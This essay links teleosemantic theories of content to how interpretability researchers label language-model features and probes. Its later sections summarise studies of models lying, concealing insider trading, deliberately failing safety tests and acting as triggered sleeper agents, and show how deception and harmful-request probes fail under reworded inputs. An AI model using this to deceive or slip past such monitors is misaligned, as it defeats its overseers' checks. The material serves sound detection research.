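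Anthropic is still developing sparse autoencoders, including a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation, described in its *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June. It has also begun to use a method that doesn't name separate features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a whole list of activations in ordinary text and another to rebuild the list from that text. The training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, rather than those that best predict activation or the output.

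Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions can include false details, such as a king who isn't in the text, so the researchers check important findings in other ways. In one check, the description of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned a rabbit just before the model completed a rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the difference between the two reconstructed lists to steer the model. The steering worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

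## Does Neander's argument support naming features after what triggers them?

A researcher who names a network feature after the texts that activate it is doing roughly what Neander did when she described what the toad's detector represents in terms of what triggers it. But Neander's conclusion depends on what natural selection favoured in the toad's ancestors, and a language model has no such ancestors. To borrow her argument, the researcher has to show that training can give a feature functions, and that these functions concern the trigger.

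### From ancestral toads to a training run

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training can play the role of natural selection. They ask whether the activations of language models meet the conditions set by each of the main philosophical theories of representation. For teleosemantics, they use the example of Neander's toads, whose states they describe in the older shorthand as responses to "small, dark, moving" objects. They argue that weights that reduce prediction error are more likely to persist during training, much as traits that increase fitness are in evolution. A configuration of weights therefore has a function, which depends on how it helps reduce the error.

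They mention one important difference: mutations are random, while training moves weights in the direction that lowers the error. They think this does not matter, because both processes create a standard of normal and abnormal performance. It may matter more than they allow. On Neander's 1991 definition, an item's function is what earlier items of its type actually did. But Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe training methods as all coming down to making small changes in the weights and checking whether those changes would have improved the result. A weight can therefore get its value from a calculation of what a change would do, even if no earlier network had that value and did well with it.

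Teleosemanticists do have looser notions of selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that Dretske based functions on conditioning and that Papineau wrote of learning. Justin Garson argued in 2011 that selection doesn't require reproduction, only that some items last longer than others because of what they do. On this view, connections between neurons could acquire functions within an animal's lifetime. A neural network's weights fit this notion fairly well, since training strengthens or weakens each one according to its effect on particular examples.

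Goldstein and Levinstein do not take the comparison with the toad any further. A fuller version might look like this:

| Toad | Language model | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection among ancestors | Repeated adjustment of weights in training | Fairly close in result, loose in mechanism |
| T5.2 neuron | Feature | Close for a single unit, loose for a direction |
| Worm configuration | Property of the text so far that activates the feature | Close |
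| Turning and snapping | Later computation and its effect on the output | Loose |
| Nutritional value of the worm | Whether the promoted token really comes next | Fairly close, except in timing |
| Energy gained from a meal | Lower prediction error | Loose |

A worm's being nutritious corresponds more closely to the text's continuing with the token that the feature promotes than to lower prediction error. Nutrition and lower error both seem to be what the process rewards, but nutrition is a property of the worm, while lower error results from what the model does. The match with the next token is still imperfect, because a worm is already nutritious when the toad sees it, whereas the next token comes after the text that activates the feature.

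Whether a feature corresponds to a T5.2 neuron depends on the kind of feature. A single unit has its own incoming weights, which training adjusted. A direction found with a sparse autoencoder has no incoming weights of its own in the model, because many weights in several layers jointly affect it. The autoencoder has weights for that direction, but researchers trained them to reconstruct activations, not to predict text. The model's training may still have given the direction a function, but tracing its history would require following all the weights that affect it.

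The toad's snapping is only a loose match for a feature's downstream effects, because T5.2 firing seems to serve only hunting, while a feature's activity may enter many later computations, some of them unrelated to each other.

### The open bracket

Take an invented feature that is a single unit. It becomes active whenever the text so far contains an opening bracket that no closing bracket has matched, and it raises the probability of a closing bracket as the next token from 0.2 to 0.6. If a closing bracket does come next, the training penalty of −ln p falls by

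ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

If any other token comes next, the penalty rises. The total probability of all other tokens has dropped from 0.8 to 0.4, so if each one's probability halves, the rise is ln 2, or about 0.69. The feature therefore lowers the average penalty if a closing bracket follows more than about 39 per cent of the time. Suppose asides in brackets are very short in the training text, so a closing bracket comes next at 60 of every 100 positions where the feature is active. The penalty then falls by an average of 0.6 × 1.10 − 0.4 × 0.69, or about 0.38 per position.

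A researcher who looked at the activating texts would probably label this feature "unclosed bracket so far". One who looked at what makes its effect worthwhile might prefer "closing bracket due", where "due" means that the next token will be a closing bracket. The labels agree about most of the cases that made the feature useful, but not about all texts:

| Text so far | What comes next | "Unclosed bracket so far" | "Closing bracket due" |
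|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge (1937 | a closing bracket | true | true |
| Missed the last train :( | the end of the message | true | false |
| Bring one of these: a | a closing bracket, as in "a)" | false | true |

The sad face plays the same role for the network as the strip of cardboard does for the toad. It contains an opening bracket, so the feature is active and the model predicts a closing bracket that never comes. If the feature's content is "unclosed bracket so far", the feature is correctly active and the prediction is poor because the text is unusual, but if the content is "closing bracket due", the feature itself is in error.

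The list marker corresponds to the stunned cricket that someone moves sideways past a toad with a lesion. The feature is normally inactive there because no bracket is open. If a researcher set its activity high, the prediction would improve. That activity would be wrong under the label "unclosed bracket so far" but correct under "closing bracket due".

### What a training update depends on

The mathematics of training shows how each of these properties could have shaped the feature. A unit multiplies each number x that it receives by a weight w and adds up the results, which gives a sum z. It then applies a fixed function f, so that its activity is a = f(z). A common choice of f leaves positive sums as they are and turns negative ones into zero. For each training example, the procedure works out a gradient for every weight, which measures how much a small increase in the weight would raise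 the penalty L:

dL/dw = (dL/da) × f′(z) × x

change in w = −η × (dL/dw)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size, and x is what the unit received through this connection. The factor f′(z) is the slope of f, which is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is silent. The factor dL/da is how much the penalty would change if the unit were slightly more active. It depends on what later layers do with the activity and on which token came next.

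For the bracket feature, let x be 1 when a bracket is open and 0 when none is. Suppose that one unit of activity adds 1.79 to the score from which the model calculates the probability of a closing bracket, and changes no other score. (That is the amount needed to get from 0.2 to 0.6, because it multiplies the odds by six and ln 6 is about 1.79.) Then dL/da = 1.79 × (p − y), where p is the model's probability for a closing bracket, and y is 1 if a closing bracket came next and 0 if it did not. With η at 0.01, the three texts have these effects on the weight:

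| Text | x | y | dL/da | Change in w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(1937", then a closing bracket | 1 | 1 | 1.79 × (0.6 − 1) ≈ −0.72 | +0.0072 |
| ":(", then the end of the message | 1 | 0 | 1.79 × (0.6 − 0) ≈ +1.08 | −0.0108 |
| "a", then a closing bracket | 0 | 1 | 1.79 × (0.2 − 1) ≈ −1.43 | 0 |

In the third row, more activity would have helped a good deal, but the weight stays the same because nothing came through the connection. If later layers ignored the feature, the weight would also stay the same, no matter how many open brackets there were, because dL/da would be zero.

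How often closing brackets follow also affects how strongly the feature comes to respond. When they follow at 60 positions in 100, the increases and decreases cancel out (60 × 0.0072 ≈ 40 × 0.0108), and the weight stays about the same. If they followed at only 30 in 100, training would weaken the connection, and the feature would promote closing brackets less.

Ignoring the refinements that real training procedures add, the final weight is its starting value plus the sum of all these changes. Each change is the product of a factor from the input and a factor from the payoff, so the problem of complex causal roles returns. The revised entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the problem of "properties mutually implicated in selection". In this case, open brackets and the closing brackets that followed them both helped shape the feature.

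Researchers can study this history far more closely than biologists can study the toad's, because they can save copies of a model during training, or run the training again and record every update. But even a complete record would not settle which of the two labels to use, because every update that changed the weight depended on both an open bracket and what came after it.

### Can anything but the trigger enter through the input?

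Neander answered the problem for the toad by pointing out that natural selection cannot favour a sensitivity that a system lacks. She did not apply this point to the update formula, but there it would mean that a feature can come to respond to a property only through x. The payoff determines whether training strengthens a response, but the response must be to something in the inputs.

The bracket feature seems to bear this out. Its activity after "The bridge (1937" is the same whether the text continues with a closing bracket or a comma, but the activity stops if the opening bracket is removed. The next token fails this test even more clearly than nutrition does. We can imagine a toad that smelled whether a worm was nutritious before it snapped, but in a model like those that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, each token's list of numbers depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the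 next token cannot affect the feature.

Neander's argument therefore supports "unclosed bracket so far" as a description of what the feature has the function of responding to. Someone who prefers "closing bracket due" can accept this, because the activation's effect on the loss is a separate term in the formula, dL/da, and the mathematics doesn't imply that content depends on x rather than on that term. As with the toad, the step from function to content needs a separate defence.

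Neander defended her view by appealing to what vision scientists need to explain. Similarly, a researcher explaining how a network gets from a text to an activation has to mention the open bracket. This is a good reason to name the feature after its trigger, but a weaker one than for vision, because researchers who study networks also want to know how the model gets from the activation to its next word. For that, they need to know what the feature promotes.

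The contrast between trigger and payoff may also shrink during training. Ancestral toads met no cardboard, but training text contains many sad faces. Suppose the feature has a second input, which is 1 just after a colon and a bracket that make a face. At each face, training lowers the weights of both inputs. At each ordinary bracket, the second input is 0, so training raises only the weight for open brackets. If the weights settle at 1 and −1, the sum z is 1 for an ordinary bracket and 0 for a face, and the feature no longer fires at ":(".

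The feature's trigger would then be "unclosed bracket that is not part of a face", which is closer to the payoff, "closing bracket due". Neander's argument would still support naming the feature after its trigger. But the more signs of the payoff a network can detect in its input, the fewer training texts there are where only one of the two labels applies.

Sensitivity also fails to decide between some triggers when naming a feature. Suppose that in the training text, by an accident of collection, a year has just appeared at exactly those positions where a bracket is open. An input for years would then always equal the input for open brackets, and if their weights started equal, both would receive the same updates throughout training. The trained feature would be sensitive to both properties, so Neander's test would not separate them. Sober's distinction between selection for and selection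 of would not separate them either, because both inputs contributed to the feature's activity and so to the lower penalty. Fodor's assumption of perfect coincidence was unrealistic for frogs, but it may hold quite often in a limited collection of text.

In computer code, "due" could also mean that the language's rules require a closing bracket later. They require one exactly when a bracket is open, so the two labels would describe the same condition, much as "three-sided" and "three-angled" describe the same polygons.

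Withrington's theory, which combines a requirement about benefit with one about causes, suggests a label between the two. The next token is no cause of the feature's activity. An opening bracket is a cause, but promoting a closing bracket helps only if the writer goes on to finish the aside. When a writer begins an aside in brackets, this leads to the opening bracket and usually to the closing one too. "Bracketed aside under way" therefore comes close to meeting both of his requirements, and it is true of "(1937" and false of ":(". (This label concerns what a writer was doing, and philosophers dispute whether a model trained only on text can represent anything beyond it; Goldstein and Levinstein reply that causal chains run from the world through text to the model's activations.)

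### Features far from the text

Neander limited her theory to sensory and perceptual states that involve no concepts, and it is not obvious which features of a language model resemble those. The best candidates are in the first layers. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, a token's list of numbers at first carries information only about that token, and later layers add information about its context. A feature that responds to the opening bracket itself is something like an early visual cell. The invented bracket feature is less like one, because it has to stay active after the bracket has passed. A feature for democracy would be much less like one than either of these.

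The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason to expect triggers to be a poorer guide to such features. He finds two principles at work in most theories of content:

- **Information.** A state represents X if it correlates with X under the relevant conditions, which may be those of evolution or training.
- **Use.** A state represents X, roughly, if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X.

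Chalmers matches each principle with a way of interpreting networks. Researchers who look for what typically activates a unit rely on information, and those who alter its activity and watch the output rely on use. He thinks information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition, and that use suits abstract concepts better but often leaves content indeterminate. He reports that many people believe neither principle is enough for a complete theory. In his own theory, something like information is central for perception, while inference is central for thought.

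A similar division could preserve part of Neander's argument. Researchers could name features near the input after their triggers, and features deeper in the network partly after their use. Neither Neander nor Chalmers proposes this for labels, and researchers would need a way to find the boundary. Arad and colleagues found that earlier features mostly reflect the input and later ones mostly affect the output, which might roughly mark it.

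Some late features may have no single trigger. For example, a feature might promote closing brackets in asides, list markers and smiley faces. These contexts may share only the fact that a closing bracket is a good continuation, so the natural label is "say a closing bracket". That sounds more like an instruction than a description. Neander allows for instructions too, since on her account the toad's firing may also direct it to turn. But instructions are not true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, motor instructions are correctly or incorrectly executed, so we would have to ask in a different way whether the feature made a mistake at ":(".

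Language models make it unusually hard to distinguish descriptions from instructions. During training, the text already contains the next token, so raising that token's probability is a prediction that may be wrong. When the model writes, it picks the next token using its own probabilities, so the same feature activity makes a closing bracket appear 60 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent. If the model has just written ":(" and the bracket feature is active, "closing bracket due" will often come true simply because the feature was active.

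Chalmers argues that researchers need to know more than which concepts are active, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may have the goal of bringing one about. He also points out that a feature can reflect something about the system without representing it. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet, which according to Chalmers is active when the model is being sycophantic. A model, like a person, could be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy.

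### Triggers that nobody can describe

The bracket example is also easier than real cases may be, because its trigger has a short name. Cappelen and Dever imagine a network, StopSignDetector, trained on photographs that people had sorted by whether they showed a stop sign. From the training, we know only that the network responds to some property S that most of the stop-sign photographs have and most of the others lack. S may be a relation among so many parts of the image that no human language has words for it.

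They support this with research on adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. A few pieces of coloured tape on a sign may be enough, though a person would still recognise the sign easily. Cappelen and Dever add that two networks can learn from the same photographs and still respond to very different properties, which happen to coincide on almost all the pictures anyone has tested.

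Neander's theory of content is compatible with this, since a network could have the function of responding to S, and could represent S, even if nobody could say what S is. But labels have to be in words. If a researcher cannot describe S, any short description of the trigger will be inaccurate, while "stop sign" at least accurately describes what the training rewarded. Toads were a favourable case here too, because Ewert could find most of what mattered to the toad by lengthening a bar in one direction or the other.

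Cappelen and Dever use the example differently, to question whether we could treat a network's outputs as reliable evidence without ascribing content to them. They hold that content depends on external factors, such as the history that connects a network with the things it classifies, and that researchers cannot find it by examining the network's internal computation. Another of their imaginary networks, SmartCredit, learned to match the scores that human assessors had given to millions of old credit cases. They appeal to that history to explain why SmartCredit's output can mean that someone is a high risk.

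Neander would agree that history matters and that a circuit's structure alone does not fix its content. But Cappelen and Dever's examples mostly concern what a network's output means. In their story, a customer points to a number from a neuron in the middle of SmartCredit and asks what it means, and the bank insists that it means nothing by itself. If that were true of every network, features would need neither kind of label.

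### What information and use can show together

There is good evidence that the bank's answer is not true of every network. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves, without describing the board or the rules. Li's team then trained probes, small classifiers that take the model's activations as input, to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes had an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

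Goldstein and Levinstein explain that a probe alone might mislead. If the activations recorded only the list of moves, a powerful probe could learn the rules and work out the board itself. The researchers therefore changed the activations so that a probe would read a black square as white. The model's next moves then fit the altered board, so the model was using the information the probe had found.

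This result supports a label such as "black piece on this square". Neander's argument favours this kind of label, since past moves determine the board and differences in the board can change the activations. The next move would be a poor label for the same activity, because the colour of a square affects whether many different moves are legal.

The bracket feature has only one effect, and the same tests would not decide between its labels. When it is active, the probability that a bracket is open is 1 and the probability that a closing bracket comes next is 0.6, far above its usual rate, so the feature carries information about both conditions. Amplifying it makes the model write closing brackets, which is appropriate whether a bracket is open or a closing bracket is due. Either label therefore satisfies both of Chalmers's principles. Chalmers does not discuss the dispute between Neander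 and Millikan, and he cites both as teleological theorists under the heading of information, even though Millikan's theory depends on use.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has tried to turn such principles into tests. According to Chalmers, she requires information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. He thinks any theory of content has to allow for error, and that this requirement does little to determine what the content is. The bracket feature illustrates his point because it can misrepresent under either label, though in different texts.

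*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes Harding's advice on choosing probes and interventions. Harding argues, for instance, that iterative null space projection, a method for erasing a property from a network's activations, fails to distinguish the content a researcher proposes from a confounding alternative. The same problem would arise with the bracket feature. Erasing information about open brackets would also erase much of the information about closing brackets to come, so a drop in the model's performance would fit either label.

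Williams and colleagues leave open whether what an internal state represents depends on its inputs, its outputs, the training examples or its relations to other internal states. But the choice of name matters less once they distinguish two senses of "feature". The word sometimes means the vehicle, which is the unit or direction inside the network, and sometimes the content, which is the thing represented. A researcher can call a unit "the open-bracket unit" just to identify the vehicle, as neuroscientists identify T5.2 neurons by a code, without implying anything about its content. The name becomes a problem when someone reads it as a statement of what the network represents as true.

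In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious about the frog itself. They distinguish three ways in which scientists speak of representations: as states that carry information, that a system could use, or that it does use. They hold that knowing what activates the frog's tectum, and that this activity leads to hunting, does not settle whether the content is more like "frog food" or "small moving objects". This holds even if frogs hunt cardboard as readily as worms, which would suggest that their prey detection uses only features that the two share. The answer depends on hypotheses about the animal's goals and about what each part of the brain contributes to them.

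Interpreting the bracket feature also depends on such hypotheses. Its activity after ":(" is an error if its task is to predict the next token, but correct if its task is to track punctuation for later layers, in which case any error lies in how those layers use it. The training penalty does not settle which description is right, because it measures only the model's final predictions and assigns no separate task to the feature.

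## Which kind of label predicts how a feature behaves on new inputs?

Researchers use a feature's label to make predictions, so they need a good label even if they leave open what the feature represents. Suppose a company wants to raise an alarm whenever a feature labelled "harmful request" becomes active. It needs to know which new inputs will activate the feature and what the model will do as a result.

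The property that triggers a feature and the property that made it useful may coincide throughout training and separate later, as the worm configuration and food did when Ewert used cardboard dummies. A label for the useful property then predicts the wrong activations. Someone who labelled the toad's T5.2 neurons "food" would wrongly expect them to ignore the cardboard and fire at a stunned cricket moving sideways. The label "small thing moving lengthwise" gets both cases right, but it doesn't explain why the rest of the toad's brain responds to the firing by triggering a snap rather than an escape.

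### Crossing the two properties

The toad experiments suggest a way to test labels. Researchers would make inputs with both properties, with each one alone, and with neither, and measure the feature's activity in each group. They would then remove the feature and see how the model's behaviour changes in each group.

Suppose a chat model has a feature labelled "harmful request", but a sceptic suspects that it responds to violent words. Researchers write 400 prompts in which the request is either harmful or harmless and the wording is either violent or not, with 100 prompts for each combination. They count how often the feature is active and how often the model refuses to answer. The prompts and numbers are invented.

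| Group of 100 prompts | Example | Feature active | Refusals | Refusals without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, violent word | How can I poison my neighbour's dog? | 96 | 95 | 40 |
| Harmful, no violent word | How can I read my ex's email in secret? | 12 | 70 | 69 |
| Harmless, violent word | How do I kill a frozen program? | 88 | 30 | 4 |
| Harmless, no violent word | How do I bake rye bread? | 3 | 1 | 1 |

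The two labels make the same predictions for the first and last groups, and these are right for 193 of the 200 prompts (96 + 97). Their predictions differ for the middle groups, where "harmful request" is right for only 24 of 200 prompts (12 + 12) and "violent word" is right for 176 (88 + 88). Over all 400 prompts, "harmful request" is right 54 per cent of the time and "violent word" 92 per cent.

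This difference could easily go unnoticed in ordinary text. If the first and last groups each supplied 49 per cent of prompts and the two middle groups 1 per cent each, the labels would be right 94.8 and 96.3 per cent of the time.

Removing the feature reduces refusals by 55 among harmful prompts with violent words and by 26 among harmless ones, so later layers use the feature to decide whether to refuse. The label "violent word" alone would not have predicted this. Without the feature, the model still refuses 69 harmful prompts that contain no violent word, so something else in the network must respond to harm. The failed label therefore does not show that the model cannot recognise a harmful request.

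Activity in 96, 91, 8 and 3 prompts would instead favour "harmful request". Activity in 96, 10, 9 and 3 would mean that the feature needs both properties, as in Agar's view of the frog.

The removal step is harder to interpret than the counting because it may disturb more than researchers intend. Makelov and colleagues also argued in 2023 that some methods of intervening on directions and larger subspaces can create "interpretability illusions". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions by Makelov and colleagues' definition.

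### Telling a test from a real request

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, carried out the counting part of this test on probes. To build a probe, researchers first choose a property, then train a classifier on activations from inputs with and without it, and name the resulting direction after the property.

Other researchers had trained probes to detect whether a language model is facing an evaluation or a real user. Their evaluation prompts mostly came from benchmarks and had a rigid format, such as multiple choice, while their user prompts were conversational. To separate purpose from format, Devbunova had a language model rewrite real users' prompts as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as casual evaluation prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation, based on activations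 from layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Real use, benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Real use, casual format | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The label "evaluation" correctly predicts the standard probe's output 51 per cent of the time, and "benchmark format" 98 per cent, when the four groups are weighted equally. The original label therefore named the wrong trigger. Rewriting users' prompts in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than to formal language.

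The second probe's success is less conclusive. Its test prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise the collections. The casual evaluation prompts are also a weak stand-in, as Devbunova acknowledges, because the first line of a dialogue may contain little sign that anyone is testing the model.

### Earlier failures: BERT and feature absorption

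Researchers had found the same problem with single neurons. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated each neuron in BERT, an older Google language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In a set from Wikipedia they were about events on particular dates, and in a set of novels they were about characters taking out documents and business cards.

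Annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of ten top sentences for neurons, compared with 14 per cent of sets drawn at random. But the patterns changed between sources of text, and neurons averaged about 2.5 distinct patterns across four sources. Random directions produced patterns just as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The top sentences along almost any direction will then resemble one another, and which sentences they are depends on the source. A label taken from one source names a wrong trigger, or at best one that holds only within that source.

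*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied a different kind of failure in sparse autoencoders, using features for the first letter of a word. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Training penalises activity, so it can favour a "short" feature that includes the direction for S. The general feature is then inactive on "short", even though the word starts with S.

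Suppose the directions for S and for "short" are perpendicular and have length 1, and the activations on "short" are their sum. Two features with an activity of 1 each give a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same activations with an activity of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ.

This is feature absorption. The label "starts with S" may be true of every word that activates the general feature and still wrongly predict that the feature will activate on "short". A list of activating texts can't reveal such exceptions, because it includes only texts that activate the feature. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider or sparser autoencoders.

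### "Reasoning" and "harmful intent"

Recent studies of ambitious labels have often found that a few words are enough to activate the feature. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the 100 features that best separated step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. They inserted a few of the words or phrases most strongly associated with each feature into text without reasoning. This measurably raised the activity of 45 to 90 per cent of the features, depending on the combination, though for some the effect was small.

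Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the remaining features by having a Gemini model search for counterexamples. The model wrote text that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and reworded real reasoning so that the feature no longer activated. It found counterexamples for all 248. Many of the features turned out to respond to openings such as "Let's break down". Failing this test doesn't show that a label is usually wrong, because the search ran for up to ten rounds and might find rare exceptions to a label that was right nearly all the time. The inserted words are better evidence that the label "reasoning" often names the wrong trigger.

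Probes for harmful requests can fail in the same way. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate one collection of malicious prompts from one of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but much less accurate on other collections. One probe for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 99.4 per cent to 0.5 per cent accuracy when it was tested on the malicious prompts in the HarmBench benchmark. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections.

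To find out what the probes were responding to, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts so that their structure changed too, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100 per cent. The probes also misclassified 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. They were responding to particular words and ways of phrasing an instruction.

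The same label predicted behaviour on new inputs in work that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025. Their probe for harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.999 on data sets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) that were not in its training data. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round.

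The new data included harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks and harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters, so a probe that responded only to alarming words would have done badly.

Smith's team had trained the probe on other jailbreaks and other harmless tasks involving harmful text, so the training data already partly separated harmful appearance from harmful intent. Wang's training data did not, which is probably an important reason for the difference in results, though the studies also used different models and measures. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks prompts, while accuracy also depends on its classification threshold, so a probe with a badly placed threshold can have a high AUROC and a low accuracy.

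The DeepMind result that attracted the most attention was a negative one about sparse autoencoders. No single autoencoder feature could separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in the training data. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did worse than the ordinary probe on the new data. One of the features that initially performed best was responding to question marks, and it did well because only harmless prompts were questions. The label "harmless intent" would have named the wrong trigger. Smith and colleagues removed this and other accidental differences between the two sets of prompts before training the final probes, which helped the ordinary probe too.

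Sparse autoencoders gave poor results, and the team gave research on them a lower priority. The autoencoder seems to have had no feature for harmful intent, so the results do not show that any label was wrong. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept, or that the autoencoder failed to recover it.

In the discussion of the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalise better. Another commenter imagined that the model has its own category, "schmarmful intent", which agrees with the human category in nearly every case. A feature for schmarmful intent would do worse on a human-labelled benchmark but might predict the model's refusals better.

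Other comparisons have also found mixed results for autoencoders. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked at whether a model registers that a question is answerable, and found that both autoencoder features and ordinary probes transferred unevenly to new data sets. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), autoencoder features did about as well as ordinary activations at detecting deception, and somewhat better in some tests where a model lies about harmful topics.

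### "Truth"

Probes for truth give some of the clearest successes and failures, because researchers can vary a statement's truth and wording independently. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 with classifiers that use only a statement's words. When trained on statements that one number was larger than another and tested on statements that one was smaller, the word classifier scored 0.00, against a chance level of 0.50. With the same statements, the probe for a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) scored 0.07, and the probe for a model with 70 billion scored 0.55.

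A score near zero means that the probe detects a real pattern that has been given the wrong name. A probe that responds to whether the bigger number comes first will classify both "nine is larger than five" and "nine is smaller than five" as true, so it will be right about every "larger than" statement and wrong about every "smaller than" statement.

Training on both kinds of statement breaks that link. For both models, probes trained this way scored 0.97 on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, while the word classifier scored 0.49. The label "truth" predicted the probes' results on a different subject, and no pattern in the wording explains them.

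The right label can also depend on the layer. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements in layers 4 to 10 have an AUROC of about 0 on the same kind of statement with "not" added. They apparently respond to whether the things mentioned go together, regardless of the "not". Probes in the middle layers transfer well to negated statements.

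In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth, including logical, ethical and fictional truth. A probe trained on any one of them worked on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the data sets together worked on all of them, so the model has a direction that separates true from false across these data sets, even though training on one kind of truth does not find it.

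The test itself may explain some of the failure on sycophancy. Ying and colleagues counted an answer as a lie if the model switched to an option preferred by a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics. A model that treated the user's opinion as evidence might switch without asserting anything it represents as false.

### "Deception"

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained a probe on pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be honest, the other told it to pretend to be dishonest, and the same true statement followed both. They then tested the probe on replies in which the model concealed insider trading, deliberately failed a safety test or lied while playing a role. The probe distinguished deceptive from honest replies with AUROCs between 0.964 and 0.999. With the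 threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary replies, it flagged 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive ones.

The label "deception" held up well in new scenes, but honest replies in those scenes also scored much higher than ordinary replies, and many exceeded the threshold. An honest confession of an earlier lie could score as high as the most suspicious ordinary replies. The probe seems to respond both to deception and to situations where deception is possible. A team using it as an alarm would need to know about both triggers.

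*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested similar probes. They scored as high as 0.992 on a data set where, as in the training data, honest and deceptive replies were identical and only the instructions differed. On role-playing, where the replies also differed, the best score was 0.706. The probes may have responded largely to an instruction to deceive, although a larger model might have given better results.

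Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, held the wording of the reply fixed. In one part of the Liars' Bench benchmark, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, even though they have been shown to know them. For Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies are such denials. A rule that only checks the reply's text for a denial of knowledge gets an AUROC of 0.916, while the benchmark's own probe gets 0.12.

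The researchers had also built "deception" directions by comparing activations when the model played deceptive and honest characters. They tested these on 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." In Llama's middle layer, none of the directions separated the lies from the honest replies better than random directions could. They had seemed to detect these lies because they responded to the wording of a denial, so "deception" was the wrong label for what triggered them.

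A direction for knowledge did better. Al Zami and colleagues derived it by comparing questions that the model could answer with questions that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. It separated lies from identically worded honest replies in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in a fourth. The control is incomplete because the lies and honest replies answered different questions.

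A lie detector can also fail a test because the test is wrong about which models are lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report in *Did you lie?* that many models trained to lie for such experiments cannot be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. They trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could check in the models' written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or word probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only told to lie.

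However, probes can sometimes detect deception that was trained into a model. Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehave after a hidden trigger, and built probes from generic pairs, such as "yes" and "no" in answer to whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probes detected when the sleeper agents were about to misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99. The label remained accurate across several triggers and base models, although Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cite later work in which such probes failed on a more realistic model.

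### When the trigger is right but the use is not

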